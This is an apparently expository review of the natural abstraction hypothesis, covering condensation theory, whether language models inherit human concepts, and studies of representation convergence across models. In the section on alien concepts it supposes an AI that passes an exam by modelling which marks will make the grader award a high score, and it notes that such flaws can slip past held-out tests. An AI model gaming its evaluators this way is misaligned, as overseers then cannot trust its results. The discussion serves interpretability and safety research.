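### Too much capacity, or too little

To show that capacity matters, the critic describes a game on a 6-by-6 board of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the square under it. The final score is the number of black squares in the top half plus the number of white squares in the bottom half. A program can play perfectly by listing what to do at each of the 36 squares, without having the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A program under pressure to be short will use those concepts to play just as well. A mind can also have too little capacity to form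 a concept. For example, a tarantula could not acquire the concept of Bulgaria from any number of history lectures.

Wentworth concedes that a system can work without natural abstractions, for example by simulating a forest molecule by molecule. But he expects that such a simulation, or learning from an enormous amount of data instead, would take exponentially more resources, and that practically all highly capable systems will therefore use natural abstractions.

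The argument depends on how large that penalty is. It is prohibitive for the forest, but listing 36 squares is only a little wasteful, and a system with memory to spare is under little pressure to stop. The theorems are only about information, so they can't establish how large the penalty usually is.

### Different goals

Suppose a second player scores points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the central 4 by 4 block. The critic expects this player to learn "rim" and "centre", and the first player to learn "top half" and "bottom half", even if the two are otherwise identical.

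Wentworth says learners do not need similar goals or constraints to arrive at the same abstractions. If learners with different goals or constraints failed to converge, he says, that would be among the clearest results falsifying the hypothesis. He does require that the goals reward fairly general-purpose abilities and that the learners acquire them. He says narrower or weaker agents will use only some of the natural abstractions, and similar goals will push them towards similar subsets. He predicts that even these agents will draw on a discrete set of abstractions rather than a continuum.

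The game is a weaker counterexample than it looks because the board starts in a random configuration. No square carries any information about another, so there is no natural latent to find, and all the structure comes from the scoring rule. Concepts in such a world have to come from goals, but the game doesn't show whether goals would override natural summaries in a world that had them.

The critic's example of honeybees is a stronger objection. Bees dance to show other bees where flowers are, and humans learned to understand the dance only by studying it for years. If convergence means that one mind can learn another's concepts through deliberate effort, it is a much weaker claim than that minds arrive at the same concepts by default.

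The critic also reports a compromise suggested by Alex Altair, another researcher in the field. Small changes in a learner's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, while a large change in abstractions would require exponentially different goals. This would make "a wide variety of minds" measurable, but the critic had found no work that developed the idea.

### Temperature and the observer

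Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent, but even thermodynamics depends on which details an observer chooses to ignore, a choice physicists call coarse-graining.

A box has a partition down the middle and half a mole of gas on each side, at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the partition leaves the entropy unchanged if the gases are the same, but raises it by R ln 2 (about 5.8 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant) if they differ. The gases might differ only in a property that nobody has yet learned to detect. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that observers who can't tell them apart are right to record no increase, because no experiment available to them would show one. But someone with a membrane that lets only one of the gases through could extract up to 1.7 kilojoules of work from the mixing at room temperature. Both are using thermodynamics correctly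 for the variables they can control.

The natural latent of a gas also depends on the variables used to describe it. If the descriptions of two pockets of gas record which of two kinds each molecule is, the proportion of the two kinds becomes part of what the pockets share, so it belongs in the natural latent. An observer who can distinguish the molecules will include the proportion, and one who can't will leave it out. Both still need the temperature, which fits Wentworth's picture of minds that use different subsets of the same abstractions.

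### What learners can find out from finite data

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents already make the same predictions, but real learners have to get there from limited experience. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers another account of why independent people form similar concepts. It gives the example of the Greeks, who at first had separate names for the morning star and the evening star and only later recognised that both were the planet Venus.

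When latents are simple, having only finite data introduces little error. Suppose the northern and southern woods have given the same indication of whether it is winter in all of 1,000 independent observations. By a standard statistical rule, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a mismatch is below about 0.3%. At that rate, observing either wood leaves at most about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about what the other indicates.

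A pair of images with 100 black-or-white pixels each has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, so no learner can estimate the probabilities of rich observations like these by counting. A learner has to assume something about the form of the pattern, and learners with different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same images.

Computation is a separate limit, because encryption can make a natural latent infeasible to discover, just as a one-way permutation can make a translation infeasible to compute. If X₂ is the message X₁ encrypted with a strong cipher and a fixed key, the message is an exact natural latent, but a learner without the key will treat X₁ and X₂ as unrelated.

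*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that data from sufficiently diverse classes can identify hidden concepts without assumptions about what type of concept they are, and gives weaker guarantees when the diversity is only partial. This supports the idea that varied experience helps learners converge. But these results assume that the full distribution of the data is known, while a learner has to estimate it from a sample.

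### Trees, colours and snow

Let X₁ be a trunk and X₂ the crown above it. You can tell from either one that the plant is a tree, so "tree" is redundant between them. But oak bark predicts oak leaves, so someone who knows only that the plant is a tree can still learn about the crown from the trunk, and mediation fails. The species explains more of the connection, and species, age and health together explain still more. Concepts finer than the everyday word therefore fairly clearly meet the criterion better.

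The case for "tree" as a natural abstraction is stronger if the observables are many different plants. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, consider points that fall into clusters, some of them close enough together to form groups. The positions of the clusters and groups are the latents that different modellers should agree on. Each species might be a cluster, and trees a group of those clusters. This would justify the core of the concept, but it would not settle whether bamboo or a banana plant counts as a tree.

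The exact shade of a colour is a better candidate for a natural latent than a colour word. Two patches of a painted wall both reveal that it is blue, but they also share its exact shade, which "blue" leaves out. Shade varies continuously, with no obvious place to divide it, and languages divide it differently. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, while many languages use one word for both green and blue. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argues that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not, since other cultures measured in yards or cubits. Even the shade depends partly on the eye, because most people have three types of colour receptor and dogs have two. Human eyesight may be the reason languages agree on colours where they do.

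People classify snow at different levels of detail. A skier distinguishes powder from crust, while a driver may care only whether there is snow on the road. An avalanche forecaster with a detailed enough description of the snow could translate it into either classification. But two coarse classifications may not translate into each other. For example, knowing whether snow is fresh or old does not tell you whether it is wet or dry. The criterion establishes that finer descriptions determine coarser ones, but leaves unclear how much detail a mind with limited memory should keep.

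### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald found to be green before that date is also grue, so the evidence up to then fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined later will be blue.

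The criterion can't be used to choose between "green" and "grue", because the translation theorem applies only to agents who already make the same predictions. If they agree that emeralds will stay green, their choice of words doesn't matter, because the grue speaker can describe the same latent by switching to the opposite word, "bleen", on the date in question. Goodman asked why anyone should predict green in the first place, which the criterion doesn't explain.

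An eye or a light meter can detect green without a calendar, so learners with ordinary sensors will find "green" easier to use than "grue". This explains the preference for "green" better than simplicity does, because for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a date. It is a reason to expect convergence, but it comes from the physics of sensors rather than from mediation or redundancy.

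### Money, and concepts that people make predictive

A banknote's paper and ink explain very little about what people will give for it. Let X₁ and X₂ be two shopkeepers' responses to the note. Either response is good evidence of whether the note is money, and whether it is money explains most of the agreement between them. Within a society that uses banknotes, "money" therefore clearly meets the criterion.

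It does so only because people already act on the concept. In November 2016 the Indian government announced, with a few hours' notice, that 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender. The notes stayed physically the same, but shopkeepers treated them differently.

The board game shows how this can happen. One commenter suggests putting both players on the same board, where each has to learn the other's categories to predict the other's moves. A spectator would need those categories too. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which player gets the board, and that player finishes with a perfect score. On 18 of the 36 squares, the final colour reveals who played. Any two patches that each contain such a square share exactly one bit, the player's identity, which is an exact natural latent. The random starting board had no natural latent, so the players' goals created this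 one.

Scientific concepts can have similar effects. In *Carving joints into nature*, Dubova and Goldstone point out that concepts lead scientists to more accurately measure the dimensions they consider relevant, and can also affect the phenomena themselves.

Two very different minds that study the same society may both need the concept of money, but a mind that developed elsewhere might have no use for it. Agreement between the first two would show that both had modelled the same people, but would be little evidence that the physical world favours the concept. The theorems also assume the probabilities are fixed, whereas a learner that trades or publishes forecasts can change them.

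### Condensation

Concepts such as "oak" and "tree" belong to different levels, and a single natural latent does not separate them. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) instead examines how to organise a collection of latents so that many different questions can be answered efficiently.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Guests may ask several questions at once. Each notebook behind the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations, the equations should go in one notebook with both tags, so that the clerk doesn't fetch them twice for a guest who asks about both subjects.

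Formally, the theory begins with some given variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which correspond to the questions. For each group A of them there is a latent Y_A, which may be empty. The latents whose groups include Xᵢ must together be enough to reconstruct Xᵢ. The cost of a question about a set B of the given variables is its *conditioned score*:

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | latents for all larger groups that contain A)

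The sum covers every group A that overlaps B. The score can't be lower than H(X_B), the information in the answers themselves. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every B.

*Elementary Condensation* (2026) works through a small example. A coin toss sets the topic to animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two words on that topic. Storing each word whole takes two bits per word, so answering a question about two words requires reading four bits. The two words contain only three bits of information, but the topic is counted twice. If the topic is stored once for all three words, with one more bit for each word, every question can be answered by reading the minimum number of bits. If the topic is stored for only the second and third words, a question about the first and second requires reading four bits again.

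Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree in the following sense. For any group of variables A, the latent for A and the latents for all larger groups containing A together determine the corresponding set of latents in the other condensation, and vice versa. For imperfect condensations, a second theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty. This bound may require a slightly wider set of latents, because information can end up in neighbouring concepts.

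In the three-word example, the topic is also a natural latent. The two theories differ when some information is shared by all the words and some by only a few. Suppose two paragraphs of three words each are in the same language but have different topics. Every word reveals the language and its own paragraph's topic. The language is the only thing all six words reveal, but it doesn't explain why words in the same paragraph share a topic, so no single natural latent covers all six. A condensation stores the language for all six words and each topic for the words in its paragraph. Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's.

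Perfect condensation still requires redundancy, because each given variable must be enough to determine every latent that contributes to it. For some data, no condensation comes close to perfect. An example is three switches where any two are independent but the number switched on is always even. If each switch has its own notebook, answering a question about all three requires reading three bits instead of two. If one notebook holds everything, answering a question about a single switch requires reading two bits instead of one.

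According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation does not yet reflect this aim, because it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

Some examples in Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) fit his view better. In one, someone takes a long series of random steps left or right. One model of the path stores the position at the halfway point, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another model divides the path at different points. Both satisfy the required independence conditions exactly, but their latents do not match one to one. Each latent in one model is nearly determined by a few in the other. Two minds could therefore share almost all their information without sharing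 individual concepts.

Eisenstat's result also relies on a particular idea of what makes a representation useful. Demski finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial and hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible. If the clerk could choose notebooks freely and storage space didn't matter, the best system would store a separate compressed answer for every question, with no shared concepts. If only storage space mattered, it would be one compressed block that nobody could read. Condensation also ignores how much computation is needed, so it does not address the objection about learnability.

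The theory provides a way to score condensations but no method for finding a good one. *Elementary Condensation* reports a first attempt to compute the score for concepts taken from small language models and synthetic data. One method was a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are active only occasionally. On synthetic data with seven planted concepts, it got 86% of the way to the best possible score. When the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, it did worse than principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The experiment did not test whether two good condensations agree. The essay proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find.

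## What the hypothesis predicts for language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of human writing. Researchers can record everything that happens inside one, which makes it a convenient place to look for concepts such as "tree". But the people who wrote the text already had the concept. If researchers find it inside the model, it may be there because the structure of the world makes it a useful concept, or only because the writers used it. The model might also predict the word "tree" very well while using concepts that no person has ever used.

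### Three explanations

Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, language models and people share concepts because they learn about the same environment. A learner that had never encountered human language would therefore form much the same concept of a tree as people do. A language model would form it by learning about trees through text.

According to the *inheritance* explanation, a language model gets its concepts from the people who wrote its training text. Their words group things in human ways, and a network trained to predict those words learns the groupings, whether or not anything in the world favours them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on interpreting AI systems, mentions a strong version in which learning a language amounts to learning its ontology, and its author thinks parts of this are right. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) supports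 a weaker version. It argues that language models have probably already acquired some key aspects of meaning, and that their meanings may resemble human ones in many ways, though not all.

Language models certainly inherit some concepts from people. A model can describe a typical Scorpio, even though date of birth barely predicts character. A system that learned about people only by watching them would have little use for star signs. Star signs do help predict what astrologers write, but, as with money, only because people already use the concept.

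The remaining explanation is *alien concepts*, in which the model predicts human text using concepts unlike ours. Wentworth discusses an extreme case in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post about his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If an AI modelled the whole world as quantum fields, its model would contain people the way a molecular simulation contains trees, but the AI would never reason in terms of people. It could pass a written exam by working out which marks on the paper would cause the grader, modelled as a physical system, to award a high score, without considering what the questions mean.

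Yudkowsky expects AI systems to have fundamentally alien ontologies, and Wentworth puts the chance that he is basically right, at least in the places that matter, at about 10–20%. Yudkowsky had written that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were very likely "incredibly alien". He was milder in a comment under the 2024 post, where he said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the AI's own workings, such as "easy to understand".

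Another commenter objects that a system with no access to human concepts couldn't learn physics from human books, so it would have to redo centuries of experiments. This is a good argument against any system that needs the books, but the quantum-field model, which nobody could build, doesn't need them. The comments also describe a more realistic possibility. Suppose a four-year-old thinks governments do bad things because evil people run them. An adult can understand this theory and predict what the child will say next without using it to think about governments. A capable AI might similarly hold human concepts as facts about how people talk, without using them in its own thinking.

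These explanations can be partly true at the same time. People may have learned the concept "tree" from their environment and passed it to the model through text. To compare the explanations, "inheritance" therefore has to mean that the model got the concept from human text and that a learner without such text would not have formed it.

### What to look for inside a model

A language model of the usual design has a direction for every word in its vocabulary, whatever happens in the rest of the network, so finding one for "tree" is not a discovery. The last step scores every possible next word by taking a weighted sum of the network's activity, with separate weights for each word, and each word's weights are a direction.

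A direction for "tree" that forms earlier in the network would be more interesting, especially if it also responds to the German "Baum" or to a passage about trunks and leaves that never uses the word "tree". The hypothesis predicts such a direction because a network with limited capacity has to pass on summaries. Inheritance from human text predicts it too, because knowing that a passage is about a tree helps the model predict many of the words that follow. If the model works with alien concepts, the human concept may appear only near the output, where the network has to produce English.

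Researchers can easily mistake something else for such a direction. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a researcher who led work on extracting features from GPT-4 describes a neuron in the much earlier GPT-2 that seemed to respond to "stop". It was inactive for most uses of "stop" and turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop". Researchers often look only at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, which can make it seem to match a concept much more closely than it does. A feature for "tree" has to be active when the text concerns a tree and inactive when it doesn't.

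Extracted features also leave most of the model unexplained. According to one comment, 16 million features from GPT-4 capture only about 10% of the model's performance, measured by the computation needed to train an equally good model. Recognisable features are therefore weak evidence about the whole network, since any alien concepts could be in the part that the features don't capture.

If the environment fixes the concepts, models should agree even when their designs or kinds of training data differ. If models instead inherit their concepts from human text, those that have read similar text should agree. Two models trained separately on Russian and English should then differ where the languages do, for example over whether light and dark blue are one colour. Models could also agree on concepts that humans don't share. One commenter rejects the hypothesis because he expects very powerful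 AI systems to converge on similar ways of modelling the world that differ from ours. Tests of whether models' representations converge therefore bear on only one of the three sub-claims unless they also compare the models with people.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, points out that image networks can memorise random labels for random images, but take longer to do so than to learn real data. He suggests that unnatural abstractions may be harder for them to find. The result shows that networks learn structured data more easily, but a learner with non-human concepts would also exploit structure, so this is weak evidence that networks share human concepts.

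A better experiment would teach a language model invented words for groupings that no language names. Some groupings would be coherent, with members that share many properties, and others would be arbitrary lists. If the hypothesis is right, the model should need far fewer examples to learn the coherent groupings. If the model has only inherited human concepts, the number of examples it needs should depend on how close each grouping is to the meaning of an existing word. A model with alien concepts might find some of the arbitrary lists surprisingly easy to learn.

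Unusual inputs should separate the explanations best, because every good predictor gives the same answer on ordinary ones. A learner that shares human concepts for the reason Wentworth gives should be unsure where people are unsure, such as whether bamboo is a tree. A learner that inherited them from human writing should make mistakes in cases people have written little about and repeat common misconceptions. A learner with alien concepts could make mistakes in cases that people find easy.

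An exchange under Wentworth's post explains why standard tests might miss those errors. Suppose a quantum-field model learns to predict a philosopher's judgements. It may do this by predicting sound waves in the room where he speaks, or the state of the computer memory that stores his books. If he leaves the room or someone clears the memory, the model still predicts the same physical quantities, but they no longer have anything to do with philosophy. Developers normally test a model on examples held back from the training data, but these come from the same source, so the accidental connection holds in them too.

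The other participant in the exchange argues that training on so much English strongly favours reliable translation between a model's own terms and ours, and that a preference for simplicity should push its terms towards those of an English speaker. He also thinks the philosopher case describes a model with implausibly detailed information about its surroundings, which is a separate problem from having strange concepts. He is right that the quantum-field model mixes the two. But a much weaker model could also rely on an accidental connection that disappears after training, so the worry about testing doesn't depend on the quantum-field example.

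### Why finding "tree" in a language model proves little

In most of these tests, the hypothesis and inheritance from human text predict the same result for everyday concepts. The text is therefore a *confound*, a second possible cause that the experiment doesn't separate from the first.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a search of a language model has a 0.9 chance of finding a simple embedding of "tree" if the hypothesis is true, and a 0.85 chance if the model has merely inherited its concepts. Finding the embedding multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by

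0.9 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06

Someone who started at 50% should move to about 51%.

Now suppose researchers search a capable system that learned without human text. The chance of success might be 0.7 if the hypothesis is true, because the system may have had less experience of trees, and 0.2 if it is false. Finding the embedding then multiplies the odds by

0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5

and the same person should move from 50% to about 78%. Failure would also be more informative. It would multiply the odds by 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38, compared with 0.1 / 0.15, or about 0.67, for the language model.

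One success with a system trained without human text would move the odds as far as 22 independent successes with language models. Finding 22 concepts in the same language model does not count as 22 independent successes, because the same writers supplied all of them.

Language models provide evidence against the view that AI systems have alien concepts. Suppose that, if a model's concepts were alien, a search for the concept "tree" would have a 0.3 chance of success. Finding "tree" would then triple the odds of the natural abstraction hypothesis relative to the alien-concepts view, and would raise the odds that the model inherited its concepts from human text almost as much. The result would make it more likely that the model has human concepts, but would barely help to determine whether natural abstraction or inheritance explains them.

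A network trained on photographs without captions may still pick up the way humans divide up the world, because people photograph things they have words for and usually center them in the frame. Systems trained on data that people did not select or arrange provide separate evidence.

Researchers might also be able to remove a single concept from the text, such as the season, which was the natural latent between two woods in the earlier example. They could train a model on farm diaries and weather reports after deleting every date and every word for a season. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still form a variable for the season, because the season connects frost on one page with bare branches on another. If inheritance is the whole explanation, we would have no reason to expect this variable. The test would be imperfect, since the diarists thought in terms of seasons when they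 chose what to write down.

### Whether it matters where the concepts came from

Someone who wants to use a present-day language model's concept of a tree may not care how the model acquired it, because they can monitor or refer to any direction that reliably tracks trees, including in unusual cases. Inheritance from human writing may even be the more useful explanation, because it also covers concepts that don't summarise anything in nature. A model could learn what "trespassing" means from legal writing even if no other kind of mind would need the concept.

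Language models' success in inheriting human concepts from text is also slight evidence for the hypothesis. A language model has no body or childhood and, if it has learned only from text, has never seen a tree. If it can still recover human concepts from written words alone, those concepts can't depend entirely on having a human brain. The evidence is only slight because the words people write already reflect their concepts.

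The question matters because future systems that start as language models could gradually lose their human concepts through a great deal of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Nothing in that process requires the system to keep a human concept once another concept earns more. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* raises a related possibility, that a model learns human concepts early because they are an easy way to improve its predictions, and later forgets them as training continues on an enormous scale.

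Inheriting concepts from human text also doesn't ensure that systems far beyond human skill will reason with them, because text contains only the concepts that people already have. If the environment favours those concepts, they remain useful to a more capable system for its own reasoning. A system that has them only because of the text will keep them for as long as it has to predict or talk to people, but may use other concepts to reason about the world. Inheritance may therefore be enough for work on today's language models, but plans for much more capable systems need the stronger claim that the environment favours human concepts.

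### How concepts may change with capability

The AI researcher Chris Olah has proposed a curve for how easily people can understand a model's concepts as it becomes more capable. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that the post was his own interpretation. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As capability rises to around human level, the concepts become clearer and more human-like. Beyond that, Olah suggests, they stay clear but become increasingly unlike human ones.

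Olah's evidence covers only the rising part of the curve: InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. The later fall was a conjecture about systems that did not yet exist. The curve also treats capability as a single quantity, but a model may be far better than any person at some tasks and worse than a child at others. If he is right, different concepts in the same model could be at different points on the curve.

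Hubinger suspects that the fall in interpretability reflects the limits of a human overseer. He thinks interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high value if AI tools helped the overseer. That would improve oversight, but it would not show that AI systems use human concepts, because an assisted overseer might understand concepts that no unaided person has ever used.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts little or no fall in the curve for perceptual concepts such as "dog", because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are much more likely to become alien. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' account of matter several times, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. Specialised concepts are also likely to diverge, since nobody would invent "pawn" before chess, and a capable system may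 invent many such concepts for its own tasks.

The argument about dogs works best for a system that has to predict how people classify animals. A system with other purposes and better data might classify them differently. Whales, which Wentworth discusses in the AXRP interview, are a precedent. They share many properties with fish, but once biologists could read genomes, classifying animals by descent became more useful for most purposes.

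Wentworth is more optimistic than Olah that people will be able to understand the concepts of very capable AI systems. In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a review of the idea's implications, he compares unfamiliar AI concepts to snow. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would immediately recognise it as a thing if they moved somewhere snowy. He expects AI systems to keep using concepts that people could also use, at least until the systems run on enough hardware to handle abstractions that cannot fit in a human brain.

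*Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, a research proposal, calls for measuring how the evidence for natural abstractions changes with model size. Evidence that rose and then leveled off would fit the hypothesis for everyday concepts. It would also fit the explanation that models inherit these concepts from human text, as long as larger models still learned mainly from text. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would also have to vary the proportion of human text in the training data.

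### Observations that would count for and against

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that if the hypothesis holds, people should be able to find natural abstractions inside neural networks. He agrees when Filan adds "If we're good enough at looking". The condition is reasonable, but it lets defenders of the hypothesis blame any failed search on poor tools. For a fair test, researchers have to state beforehand which learners it covers, how to search them, and how simple an embedding must be. Wentworth also says that his current framework handles mathematical abstractions badly, so the table is limited to concepts of physical and social things.

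| Sub-claim | Would count for it | Would count against it | What Wentworth has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | In detailed simulations of realistic systems, a few variables capture everything that reaches distant parts. | Predicting distant parts takes more and more variables as the simulation becomes more detailed. | This is an empirical question, and such simulations are the way to test it. |
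| Convergence | Capable learners with different designs and goals, and no human text, form concepts that translate easily into one another. | Capable learners in the same environment form concepts that do not translate, or choose from a continuum of possible concepts. | Failure to converge across different goals or constraints would be among the clearest refutations. Differences between narrow or weak systems, or between learners in different environments, would not refute it. |
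| Human-compatibility | The concepts that such learners share match everyday human ones, including in unusual cases. | The learners agree with one another on concepts that people do not recognise. | A few human concepts that miss the natural boundaries would not refute it, and neither would borderline cases such as whales. If people constantly confuse each other when they use a word, it probably has no natural abstraction behind it. |

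## Whether AI models' representations converge on one another

Most experiments on convergence were designed to test a related claim, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that AI models' representations grow more alike as the models improve, because they approach the same statistical model of reality. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) takes the name from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a network trained on either should come to represent that world in the same way.

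### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented a set of photographs in similar ways, while the weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations of the captions matched the vision models' representations of the images.

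"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the range further. The point about size is in tension with Wentworth's argument that limited capacity forces a learner to summarise. They can both be right if large networks still favour simple solutions, but convergence then depends on how strongly they do.

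The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world. It concerns networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Such a network learns to make the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Suppose that snow and skis each appear in one scene in 100, and both appear in one scene in 500. They occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 20, or about 3. If each thing in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one word, these frequencies are the same for images and words. A network trained on either therefore arrives at the same similarity for this pair and for every other pair.

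The Platonic hypothesis requires more agreement than the natural abstraction hypothesis. In its idealised world, every observation contains all the information about what it depicts, so networks have nothing to discard and should agree on the whole table of similarities. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, minds need to agree only on natural latents, which contain just what separate parts of the world share. Incomplete agreement is therefore a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis. The Platonic hypothesis also doesn't include the claims that the shared representation divides into separate concepts or that people would recognise them, so it corresponds only to the sub-claim of convergence.

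Huh and colleagues accept that real observations are incomplete. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and few sentences convey what a solar eclipse looks like. They expect the amount of information the inputs share to limit how closely models' representations agree. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed captions, and the longer versions matched the images better.

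### What the similarity scores measure

Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so researchers can't compare their activity neuron by neuron. Instead, they give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network represents as similar.

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, is a score for global geometry. For each model, one makes a table K of the similarity between every pair of inputs, and adjusts it so that its rows and columns average zero. The score is close to an ordinary correlation between the two tables:

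CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

*Neighbour overlap* uses much less of the table. For each input, it lists the ten nearest inputs in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. A score of 0.16 means the lists share 1.6 of their ten inputs on average. Stretching all the large distances leaves every list unchanged but can lower CKA.

Neither score reveals whether two models share individual concepts. In the earlier gear example, one mind records speed ω and temperature T, and the other records the mixtures aω + bT and aω − bT. For the second mind, the squared distance between two gears is

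2a²(Δω)² + 2b²(ΔT)²

If a = b, this is a fixed multiple of the squared distance for the first mind, so both scores are perfect, even though neither mixture is a speed or a temperature. If a is much larger than b, the second mind places gears close together mainly when they turn at similar speeds. Both scores can then be low, even though the two minds have the same information. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim about a representation should state which changes count as mere redescription. CKA is unaffected by rotation and uniform rescaling, but unequal stretching can change it.

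The highest overlap that Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models was 0.16, and they left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise. With 1,024 inputs, each has 1,023 possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would share about 10/1,023, or 1%, of their lists of ten nearest neighbours. An overlap of 0.16 on a set of that size is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ.

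### Why wider and deeper models score higher

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without agreeing more. One cause is width, the number of values in a representation. Suppose two models turn each input into random numbers unrelated to the input or to the other model's numbers. When the width is large, random representations lie almost at right angles to one another. Each model's table of similarities between inputs then shows each input as similar to itself and to almost nothing else, so the two tables look alike. For simple random noise of width d and n inputs, the similarity score CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for a width of 256 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192.

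The chance level is lower for real activity than for random noise because real activity is less spread out, but it still rises with width. The models in the study ranged in width from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on width.

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance because they have more layers to compare. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of producing a high score by luck, the chance of at least one would be 76%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

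To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold, and rescale the real score:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold become zero, and a perfect score stays at one. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. This procedure is called *null calibration*.

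They applied it to 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of models, drawn from three families of language model and five of vision model. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far away those neighbours were. A smaller comparison of video and language models gave the same pattern.

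Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which data points are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They present it as a refinement, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. The 0.85 figure measures how steadily neighbour overlap rises with capability, and the overlap itself can still be small. The three language-model families also date from 2022 and 2023, which is a limitation for a hypothesis about where models end up as they improve.

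### Whether the correction removes too much

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make global convergence disappear. The threshold comes from the pair of layers that scores highest on shuffled data, which may not be the pair that agrees best on real data. The threshold also rises as a model's activity spreads over more dimensions. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a large one has 0.58 and 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.24, so the large model scores lower after the correction despite its higher raw score.

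Calibration similarly changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, one of the language model families. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models, without looking at how well the models matched. When they compared the models only at the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best match, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend.

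LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so its trend alone is weak evidence. But the objection to the method is sound, and a correction for spurious agreement should not depend this much on which layers are compared. Gröger and colleagues claimed only that calibrated evidence for global convergence was missing. Shi and colleagues accept that raw scores need a baseline, so they don't restore the original result. Whether models converge on a global geometry therefore remains open.

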